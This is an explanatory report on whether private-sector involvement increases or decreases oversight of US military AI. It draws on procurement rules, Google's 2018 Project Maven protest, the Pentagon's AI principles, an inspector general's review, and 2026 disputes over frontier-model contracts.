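# Does Private-Sector Involvement Increase or Decrease Oversight of Military AI?

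## What counts as oversight of military AI, and who carries it out?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, planning, weapons or administration. It includes software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, programs that steer uncrewed boats, and chatbots that help office staff write memos. In the United States the main customer is the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. The Department gets much of its AI from private companies. Some are long-standing weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, and others came out of the technology industry. Among the latter, Palantir sells software for combining and analyzing data, and Anduril makes drones and the software that runs them. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose models.

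People who follow military AI purchases disagree about whether they make military AI easier or harder for outsiders to check. Government policy favors buying. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but lets them develop their own where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product.

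Some definitions of military AI are narrower. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, leaves out logistics, health services and personnel work, which mostly do not raise the same problems under international law. The wider definition suits the question of oversight better, because the same product can be used in both an office and a command post. The Pentagon unit that began spreading general-purpose models in 2024, for example, was responsible for areas ranging from weapons development to administration, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that also does advocacy. Goussac and Boulanin also point out that military AI is usually a component, which matters to anyone trying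 to find it. One weapon may contain several AI parts that the military acquired in different ways.

### What the companies do, and how much the Pentagon buys

Companies can have several roles in a military AI system. The prime contractor signs the agreement with the government and is responsible for the whole job, while subcontractors work for the prime. An integrator combines other firms' products into one system. Palantir does this with the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 effort to find objects in drone video. A cloud host supplies storage and computing power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a contract worth up to $9 billion for this since 2022. A model supplier provides the AI model that other firms build on.

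Firms often hold more than one role, and their roles change. Google both hosts data and supplies a model. Anthropic's model reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. For a drone-swarm contest in 2026, the software firm Applied Intuition led an entry that was meant to use OpenAI's model to turn commanders' spoken orders into machine instructions. A firm's role largely determines what it can see of the military's work and what it could switch off.

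There is no public figure for the Pentagon's total spending on AI. Intelligence units can keep their AI spending classified, and the Pentagon's AI inventories are secret. The best available count, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026), found that the Pentagon held 1,319 of the federal government's 1,743 AI contracts, with a potential value of $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent of the total. Potential value is the most that could be spent, and agencies across the government had committed only $7.2 billion of a possible $91.8 billion. Both this paper and the same researchers' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Brookings, 2026) count only contracts labelled as AI, so they can miss software that arrives inside an aircraft or an office-software upgrade.

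The $90.7 billion also does not measure Silicon Valley's share. Dawson and colleagues list the largest vendors by contract value as Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and the last three are mainly government-services firms.

The newcomers still receive a small share of defense spending. The Pentagon committed $521 billion to unclassified contracts in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026), which could report the figure only after the Department's standard 90-day delay. Palantir and Anduril received about $900 million each that year, together roughly a third of one percent of the total, while Lockheed Martin received $76 billion. Lackey's *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) also puts the defense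 technology sector's share below 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars, though he works for a vendor and is arguing for more AI spending. But Toh and Ayoub calculate that between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defense revenue typically rose 54 percent a year and Anduril's 143 percent.

### Three steps, and a drone-video example

Oversight means that someone outside the team that uses a system can learn what the system does, judge it, and get the people in charge to change or stop it. Transparency, the availability of information about a system, is necessary for oversight but far from sufficient.

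In a hypothetical case, an Army brigade buys a classifier that analyzes drone video and labels each vehicle as military or civilian. The company that sells it advertises 95 percent accuracy.

To oversee the software, an official at headquarters, a congressional aide or a reporter first has to find out that the brigade uses it, and for what. Using it to mark where an analyst should look is very different from using it to add to a list of targets, even if the code is identical.

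The advertised accuracy isn't enough to judge a classifier. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and 40 of them are military. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time about each kind will correctly flag 38 military vehicles, but it will also flag 5 percent of the 960 civilian ones, or 48. The company's claim of 95 percent accuracy is true, yet more than half of the flags are wrong. To see this, an outsider needs the error rates for each kind of vehicle and a fair idea of the mix of traffic, preferably from footage like the brigade's own rather than the company's demonstrations.

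An evaluation counts as oversight only if somebody acts on it. A tester who has done this calculation must be able to get the brigade to stop using the flags for targeting, or get the company to retrain the model.

Different people can easily end up responsible for different steps. The company's engineer may know the classifier's error rates and be able to update it, but not know that the brigade uses its flags to pick targets. A member of Congress can cut off the money but may never hear of the classifier.

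### The overseers

Six groups do most of the overseeing in the United States, and they differ in which steps they can manage.

| Who | How they learn | What they can judge | What they can change or stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracting officers and military testers | Contract paperwork, trials | Performance, if they have data and experts | Can refuse delivery, demand fixes, or end a contract |
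| The inspector general (the Department's internal watchdog) | Internal records and interviews | Whether a program followed the rules | Can recommend changes and report to Congress |
| Congress and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Hearings, audits, reports required by law | Cost, legality, management | Congress can change the law or the budget; GAO can recommend |
| Courts | Filings from the parties to a case | Whether someone broke a law or a contract | Can block an action or order the release of records |
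| Press and public | Leaks, company statements, requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Whatever the documents allow | Can apply pressure |
| The company and its staff | The product itself, sometimes records of its use | Technical quality, often better than anyone | Can refuse work, alter the product or withdraw it, as far as the contract allows |

Testers and contracting officers are closest to the system, but they are short of staff and information. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, began asking vendors to explain on worksheets how their systems met the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit's review a year later found that vendors tended to omit sensitive information or even basic details of their algorithms, and that the Department relied on them to monitor themselves. Defense Secretary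 Pete Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of 268 major weapons systems. Expertise is scarce in other agencies too. Officials at all five agencies examined in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) said they had trouble getting access to data scientists and software engineers.

The Army's augmented-reality headset illustrates how the other official overseers work. Microsoft held the contract, worth up to $22 billion. In 2022 the inspector general reported that program officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the device. At a congressional hearing in 2023, Representative Robert Wittman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from it. Anduril took over as lead contractor in 2025. Outsiders were able to learn of the problem and judge it, but the program had already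 cost about $1.5 billion by the time of the hearing.

Congress often depends on what the Defense Department chooses to tell it. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development. The Department disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had needed that review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Since 2025, the law has required it to tell the defense committees when it waives the policy, and for how long.

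### Four ways to buy

How much an overseer can demand depends heavily on the type of contract.

**The standard federal contract** follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for purchases. Officials define what they need, compare offers, sign, and then monitor the contractor's work. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that full negotiation under these rules gives an agency the most freedom to set terms on use, data and transparency. Agencies tend to avoid full negotiation for AI because it is slow. A 1962 law requires contractors to certify their cost data when competition is weak. Congress has raised the minimum contract size for this requirement from $100,000 to $10 million and exempted firms that do not usually work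 for the military.

**The commercial purchase** is also a FAR contract, under streamlined rules for things that a seller also offers to the public. The government starts from the seller's customary terms, including its acceptable use policy, and Tillipman argues that this makes audit rights and transparency requirements hard to get. Sales to other customers are supposed to keep the price competitive. In the 1990s, though, Congress widened the category to products "of a type" that the public uses. Toh and Ayoub found that the Department had applied it to licenses for the Maven Smart System and to Anduril's uncrewed boats. Few civilian buyers need software that handles classified information or boats that carry weapons, so civilian sales are a poor guide to what the Department should pay for them.

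**The other transaction agreement (OTA)** falls outside the FAR. Congress created it in 1989 for research and later extended it to prototypes and production. Officials and the company start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". A prototype agreement must meet one of four conditions, the most familiar being that a firm new to defense work or a nonprofit research institution takes part. Pentagon commitments through OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, a total that includes howitzers and satellites as well as AI. In July 2025 the Department signed OTAs worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GAO warns that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency, though officials could negotiate strict audit rights. Of 18 weapons programs that GAO studied, ten planned to move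 to standard contracts for production, and officials cited better insight into contractors' costs as one reason. Congress has even less insight into OTAs. The Department's report to Congress for 2023 identified 48 standard production contracts that had followed from OTAs, but GAO found that only seven fit that description.

**The subcontract** is an agreement between two companies. The government usually has no contract with the subcontractor and reaches it through terms that the prime contractor passes down. The subcontractor can also be hard to identify. Half of the prototype OTA money goes through consortia, which are groups of firms with a managing organization that signs for them. GAO found that 395 of 2,431 recent records listed the managing organization as the firm doing the work. In the drone-video example, the brigade's paperwork might list a familiar integrator but not the start-up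 that trained the classifier.

### Two claims about private companies

Those who expect private involvement to increase oversight argue that it brings in more people who can scrutinize military AI. A technology company has employees who may object, investors who want to know about risks, reporters who cover it, and contracts that can end up in court. The usual example is Google, whose part in Project Maven set off staff protests in 2018. OpenAI went further in 2026, saying of its own agreement with the Pentagon that it can "independently verify" that the military respects OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because its models run only in the cloud and under its own safety controls. Tillipman replies that the terms deciding who wins when those controls block a lawful use are not public.

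Anke Allenhöfer makes another argument on this side in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). She argues that buying gives a government leverage while engineers are still making the choices that are hard to undo. The government can exclude products that fail legal requirements, favor those that are easy to audit, and write into the contract a new review each time the software changes substantially. Allenhöfer, who is lead counsel at a defense technology company, describes what governments could do and gives no example of a contract that has worked this way.

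Toh and Ayoub make the opposing claim, that commercial supply hides military AI. They argue that Congress and the public often cannot obtain even basic information about which systems the Pentagon adopts and how well they work, and that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor them because so many are proprietary. Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion from contract law. She writes that the public dispute is about companies restricting the government, but the more serious failure is that the government does not secure the protections it needs from companies.

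The White House issued a memorandum in June 2026, after a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its model. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. If agencies carry this out fully, a company may still learn how the military uses its system and judge that use, but it will lose most of its power to stop it. The claim that private-sector involvement increases oversight would then have to rest on staff, reporters and courts.

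A claim that companies increase or decrease oversight needs a comparison, and the fair one is with the same system, for the same use, built without a technology company. If Army engineers had written the brigade's classifier, no trade secret would keep testers from its code or training footage, but there would also be no company staff to protest and no press release to quote. Much of the secrecy would remain, because it comes from the military's own rules. GAO had to pick its Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, and classification does not depend on who wrote the software. Cuts to the testing office also affect oversight of both military-built and company-built systems.

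Comparing a Palantir contract with an ideally open government program would therefore mean blaming the company for secrecy that the Army might have imposed anyway. The opposite mistake is to compare a famous corporate controversy with an in-house program unknown to outsiders and credit the company for the difference in public scrutiny. Programs that stay entirely secret cannot be counted, which limits how firm any answer can be.

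The comparison also works better for some systems than for others. Lockheed Martin is a private company with designs to protect, so a system built without a technology company may still involve a contractor. Army engineers could plausibly build a vehicle classifier, but they have no equivalent of a frontier model. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford researchers cited by GAO. The nearest alternative to a company's frontier model is an open-source model that the military adapts and runs on its own computers.

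## What did Google's part in Project Maven bring to light?

The Pentagon never hid Project Maven itself. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set it up in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told a new team to label drone video, obtain algorithms to detect and classify objects in it, and build those algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day rounds. The campaign against the Islamic State would come first. Work also named the supervisors, all from within the Department. The undersecretary for intelligence was in charge, a steering group with members from the armed services, the Joint Staff and the Department's legal office was responsible for oversight, and Work received monthly updates.

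At the time, officials talked about Maven fairly freely. Its chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, described it at a technology conference that summer. He wanted software that could find 38 classes of objects, and hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", and that the only way to build such a system was "with commercial partners alongside us". In October, more than 300 people from industry and academia heard about the project at an event, according to the website of Air University, the Air Force's education center. In December, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the military was already using Maven's technology against the Islamic State.

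By the end of 2017, a careful reader could therefore learn what Maven was for, who ran it, and that it was being used in a war, but the names of the companies supplying it were much harder to find.

### A subcontract and a promise of silence

Google had won part of the work in September 2017, on an 18-month deal. It was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology services company in Virginia that held the Pentagon contract. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) pointed out that this arrangement obscured Google's relationship with the Pentagon from the public.

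Google and the Defense Department had also agreed to limit publicity about the deal. Aileen Black, who worked on Google's sales to the government, told colleagues that same September that the deal included "terms that prevent press releases from happening without our mutual consent". The Defense Department, she added, "will not say anything about Google without our approval". The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) made these messages public eight months later. This part of the secrecy came from the terms of the deal, not from classification. If Black described those terms correctly, Google had a veto over what the department told the public about the company.

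Black warned that outsiders could use FOIA to learn about the contracting process and that Google's role "will eventually get out", and suggested that the company might do better to announce it first. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried more about announcing it, calling the subject "red meat to the media", and Google made no announcement.

### The disclosure and the staff letter

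Gizmodo broke the story of Google's part in Project Maven on March 6, 2018, and The Intercept also reported it that day. An internal memo had revealed the deal, according to WNYC Studios, which interviewed the Gizmodo reporter Kate Conger. Google confirmed its involvement within hours (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, Conger later wrote that many Google employees had found out when the public did.

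By April 4, more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, according to Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They argued that Google "should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned in May. More than 90 academics released an open letter that month, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By June, more than 700 academics had signed a letter calling on Google to end the contract.

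Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at a company meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But in the leaked emails, which The Intercept published on May 31, Black had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

The Intercept took the last figure as Google's expected revenue. Black's wording could also refer to spending on the whole program, of which Google would get only a share. The $9 million and the $15 million may also count different things, such as money already committed and money planned. Even on the interpretation most favorable to Greene, the sales team saw Maven as a path to much larger contracts. Black tied it to the Pentagon's coming cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion, and wrote that the Pentagon was "really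 fast tracking" Google's security certification for government cloud work.

On June 1, the day after the emails appeared, Greene told her division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), a Bloomberg story in Fortune. By then the letter had more than 4,000 signatures. Journalists attributed the decision to the staff protest. The protest and the press coverage reinforced each other throughout, so there is no good way to tell what either would have achieved alone.

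| What the public learned | When | Channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven's purpose, its leaders, its need for commercial partners | 2017 | Official articles and speeches |
| Google's role, by way of ECS Federal | March 2018 | Press reports based on inside information, then Google's confirmation |
| The scale of staff opposition | April 2018 | Petition, reported by the press |
| The money, the publicity terms, and that Amazon also had Maven work | May 2018 | Leaked emails |
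| Google's decision to leave | June 2018 | People who heard the staff announcement |
| That another technology company would take over, still using some Google computing | March 2019 | Leaked email |
| How the Pentagon monitored later Maven contracts | January 2022 | Inspector general's report, with passages removed |

Nearly everything in the table about Google's role came from inside Google, which is good evidence that technology companies bring in more people who can expose military AI. A team of Air Force programmers would probably not have produced 4,000 signatures or a leaked sales forecast. But the commercial deal also created some of the secrecy that the leaks uncovered, since an Air Force team would have had no subcontractor to conceal and no publicity clause. Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) called the episode a "rare role reversal"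 in which the Department's messaging was more open, or at least more consistent, than its contractor's.

### What outsiders could judge

Google said in its defense that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". People outside the company could test that statement, mostly with official information. Work's memo placed Maven within the campaign against the Islamic State. The Department had also announced, as The Intercept noted in its first story, that analysts were using Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East. Google accurately described the software, which labeled objects for a person to look at, but left out how that person might use the results.

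The Google engineers on the project knew far more about its intended use than the thousands of colleagues who signed the letter, so they were in a better position to judge it. In October 2017 a team from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the drone analysts who would use the product and start testing it the following June. The engineers worked with the military continually, even on the design of the user interface. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept also obtained, the team was considering the customers' interest in "more challenging use-cases". The public learned what the engineers knew only because somebody leaked the timeline.

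The emails and timeline reported by The Intercept contain little about how often the software mistook one kind of vehicle for another. The signatories objected to Google doing the work at all, so a more accurate classifier would not have satisfied them. The affair was much less informative for outsiders who accepted military AI in principle and wanted to know whether this system was good enough to use.

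### Google left and Maven continued

The protest changed what Google did, but it is hard to find a change in Maven itself. A month after the story broke, while signatures were still coming in, the Pentagon allocated another $100 million to the project. Google kept working on it until the contract expired, nine months after Greene's announcement.

In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another, unnamed technology company would take over the Maven work. He said the company would use ordinary Google cloud computing for some of it, but not Google's AI services, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. In the end, Google's objection covered supplying the image recognition but not renting out the computers. Palantir later became the main company behind Maven's successor software.

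PBS called Google's exit a "roadblock" for the Pentagon's AI efforts, but also reported that other companies had since "filled the vacuum". A supplier's staff can make a program slower or more awkward to run, at least for a while. Stopping Project Maven would have required every capable supplier to refuse, or someone with authority over the program to object.

Maven also became harder to investigate. According to a 2026 Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Maven has been exempt from reporters' FOIA requests since shortly after the Google controversy, and its budget is classified. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the exemption was a reaction to the publicity. Black expected in 2017 that FOIA would eventually expose Google's role, and someone in her position today would have less reason to worry about such exposure.

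### Two sets of principles

Google published its AI principles on June 7, 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technology meant mainly to injure people or directly help others injure them, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

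This was narrower than the letter's demand that neither Google nor its contractors build any warfare technology. It isn't clear that the weapons pledge would have ruled out Maven, since Google had always maintained that Maven was non-offensive. The pledge did give employees and reporters a written standard to hold the company to. It's less clear that the standard could last, since by 2026 Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", over the objections of close to 600 employees (Fortune, 2026).

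The Pentagon wrote principles as well. In July 2018, a month after Google's decision, it asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the defense secretary, for ethical principles on AI. Many of the Board's members came from the technology industry, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had previously been the chairman of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

Accounts differ on how much the protest prompted the request. Klare (2019) draws the strongest link in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, written for the Arms Control Association's magazine. He writes that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the request following the revolt at Google, and that the Department's leaders feared more resistance of the same kind. Defense One called the effort a response to Maven "in part". But the Board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, told the same outlet that the demand came from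 within the Department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy.

The official documents do not credit the protest. The Defense Innovation Board's proposal, *AI Principles*, does not mention it. In a longer supporting document, the Board links its work to the 2019 NDAA, in which Congress had told the Department to develop ethical policies for AI. The Pentagon's announcement that it had adopted the principles does not mention Google either. These omissions are weak evidence that the protest had no influence, because a defense ministry has little reason to credit people who had just walked away from it. Officials were also open about wanting the industry back. Marcuse said that published principles would address the concerns of "partners and potential partners", and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, said in 2020 that they were helping the Pentagon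 regain support from technology companies. Most likely, the Department had its own reasons to want principles, and the protest made them urgent and shaped whom they were meant to reassure.

The Board did much of this work in public. Over 15 months it held two public listening sessions and three closed roundtables, heard from more than 100 experts, and collected almost 200 pages of public comments. Participants included Fei-Fei Li, by then back at Stanford, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had helped write the academics' letter against Maven. Little of the Pentagon's AI work had been this open to critics. However, Defense One reported that the Department's leaders would decide behind closed doors how to put the principles into practice, which is the part that matters most for any particular system.

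The Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department adopted all five in February 2020, but it changed the wording, and the changes are visible when its announcement, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, is set beside the Board's text:

| Principle | The Board's proposal (2019) | The Department's version (2020) |
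| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | People remain responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | People remain responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | Take deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would cause harm | Take deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias |
| Governable | Allow "human or automated" shutdown of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Be able to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

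The missing word "outcomes" seems the most significant of these, since outcomes are what an outsider would most want somebody to answer for. The phrase "human or automated" had been a late amendment. Klare says the Board added it because some members thought the earlier draft left too much to chance. But the Department also added that its staff must exercise "care" as well as judgment.

Suchman told reporters that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because a word like "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. Shanahan replied that the principles were deliberately broad to keep them from going out of date. They did give critics a public standard for judging a system, if critics could find out enough about it. The Department's announcement does not name any program that would have to change, or give people outside the military a way to complain that a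 program falls short.

### What the inspector general examined

The fullest official account of how the Pentagon supervised Maven's contractors is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). It covers three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and a group of other academic institutions. All five were awarded between September 2018 and February 2020, so the evaluation leaves out Google's 2017 deal but includes ECS Federal, the company through which Google had worked.

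The inspector general reviewed whether officials had monitored these awards according to federal and Pentagon purchasing rules, and concluded that they had. A representative from the Army Research Laboratory and a technical monitor from Maven met the contractors every week to discuss progress and spending. The monitor reviewed test reports, and the Maven team checked the algorithms' performance at each round of testing and fielding. The laboratory's representative told the evaluators that the work needed heavy oversight because few people in the Department understood AI development.

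The inspector general criticized Maven's staff for never formally documenting the many measures and procedures they had invented because the standard ones did not fit AI. The inspector general warned that lapses would become more likely as the project grew and people left, and that other programs could not learn from undocumented methods. The Maven team then produced a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and the inspector general closed the recommendation on documentation. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider adopting Maven's methods more widely, was still open when the report came out.

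This is better supervision than critics of commercial military AI might expect. The standard contract made it possible by letting officials write reporting duties into each contract and then enforce them. But the technical monitor on all the contracts was the chief of Project Maven, whose own program depended on the contractors succeeding. The Army representative was more independent but relied on the monitor for inspection reports. Under the three-step test, people close to the program could learn, judge and demand fixes. The inspector general checked that they had done so, mostly from documents and interviews because the pandemic ruled out site visits.

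The evaluation did not aim to determine whether the algorithms were accurate enough or how commanders used the results. The inspector general had looked at Maven more broadly in November 2019, but that report is classified. The released text of the 2022 report has passages missing and lists no subcontractors under ECS Federal, so readers could not learn from it whether another well-known technology company had quietly replaced Google.

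## Do employee protests still check military AI contracts?

Employee protests can work as oversight if staff know about the contract, have enough bargaining power to make management listen, and can speak up without losing their jobs. The protest by Google employees against Project Maven worked this way in 2018. Staff at Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have protested against military AI since then but have achieved much less.

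### Finding out about the deal

Unlike with Maven, Google's employees learned of its next big military AI deal before the company signed it. In February 2026, two months before the signing, reporters wrote that Google was close to letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, posted an objection in a staff discussion channel. According to his *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organizing in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately.

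Senior managers kept telling staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Google signed on April 27 without telling them. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, the senior executive who had handled the end of Maven, and it did not mention a deal. A week later, many employees hadn't heard of the contract, and some hadn't heard of the staff letter against it, a DeepMind researcher said in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

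Google has also made it harder for staff to discuss its contracts with each other. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company responded to that episode by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2025, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, began sharing news articles about Google's cloud contract with Israel after a manager refused to put the subject on a team meeting's agenda. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she says moderators deleted the posts that contained the word "genocide" for breaking a rule on "aggressive language".

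Staff know even less about what happens after a contract is signed. With Maven, somebody inside Google knew what the software was for and could leak it. The people who build Gemini make a general-purpose model, and the Pentagon decides what to do with it. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that employees who signed the April letter pointed out that Google cannot monitor use on air-gapped networks, which are not connected to the internet, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard. An employee can still object to such a contract in principle, but is unlikely to be the one who reveals that the military has misused the model.

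### Google's bargaining table

The April letter asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep Google's AI out of all classified work. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reported more than 560 signatures that day, while AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The total later reached about 1,000, compared with more than 4,000 for the Maven letter.

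Google signed at 4 p.m. on the day the letter came out, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), so management can hardly have considered the letter for long. The next day, Walker told staff that Google had "proudly" worked with defense departments since its earliest days and would continue to do so. He added that its approach matched that of other major AI labs, and that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems.

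In 2018, Google could not so easily have pointed to other labs that had accepted similar terms. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had done so. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that can bar a company from government work. Protesters were therefore asking Google to take a risk that those five companies had avoided and that had just gone badly for Anthropic. Layoffs have also weakened employees' leverage. Laura Nolan told Fortune that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers, which makes a threat to resign less frightening to an employer.

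The protesters had also lost a written promise. On February 4, 2025, Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its 2018 AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He justified the change by the need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out to his colleagues that this contradicted the removal. According to Turner, the test is now whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He asks how Google can apply that test when it does not know what the military will do with the model, and it's hard to see a good answer.

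Hassabis has said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to a stricter condition, that none of DeepMind's technology would be used for military or intelligence purposes. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that a seat at the table achieves little and that society instead needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

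Before giving up, Turner had focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, reasoning that Google would not mind losing a hundred ordinary engineers but might mind losing a few stars. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and about 250 employees signed a petition asking him to oppose the deal. Dean did sign a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body inside Google. The body could not veto a contract, but any decision by management to override its advice would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy officials, who never gave Turner an assessment.

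Turner believes Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding restriction, but he admits this is a guess. Dean left Google some weeks after Turner's essay came out, and nothing public connects his departure to the contract. So nobody outside Google knows whether an ultimatum from such a prominent employee would have worked.

### An effect on the buyer

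The protests worried the Pentagon. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the staff revolt. The brief that Dean and other researchers signed added to their concerns. A former official said some in the administration feared Google might agree to a deal and then back out again. These sources were anonymous, but their account makes sense, because a supplier is risky if its staff can force it to withdraw.

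That gives employees some power, but a buyer who fears a walkout can respond by choosing firms whose staff are less likely to protest or by writing contracts that stop a supplier from leaving. The White House's June 2026 memorandum calls for safeguards of this kind. Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, similarly barred both companies from shutting down their services, so employees who asked their company to pull out were asking it to break the contract.

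In February 2026, unions and other worker groups at the cloud companies Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft asked their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands, both for themselves and on behalf of the AI labs they invest in, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The request was sensible because the military often uses a lab's model through another company's cloud. Microsoft filed its own brief in support of Anthropic, but it accepted the Pentagon's terms for itself, according to Fortune's list of firms that did so.

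This February, Google dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The contest was for a specific weapon, so the reviewers knew what they were judging. A contract for general access to Gemini is harder to reject on those grounds because it doesn't name a use that specific.

### Did backlash change OpenAI's contract?

The best evidence that protest can still change a contract is OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, which the company announced on February 27, 2026, hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. By March 2, chief executive Sam Altman had published new language barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement.

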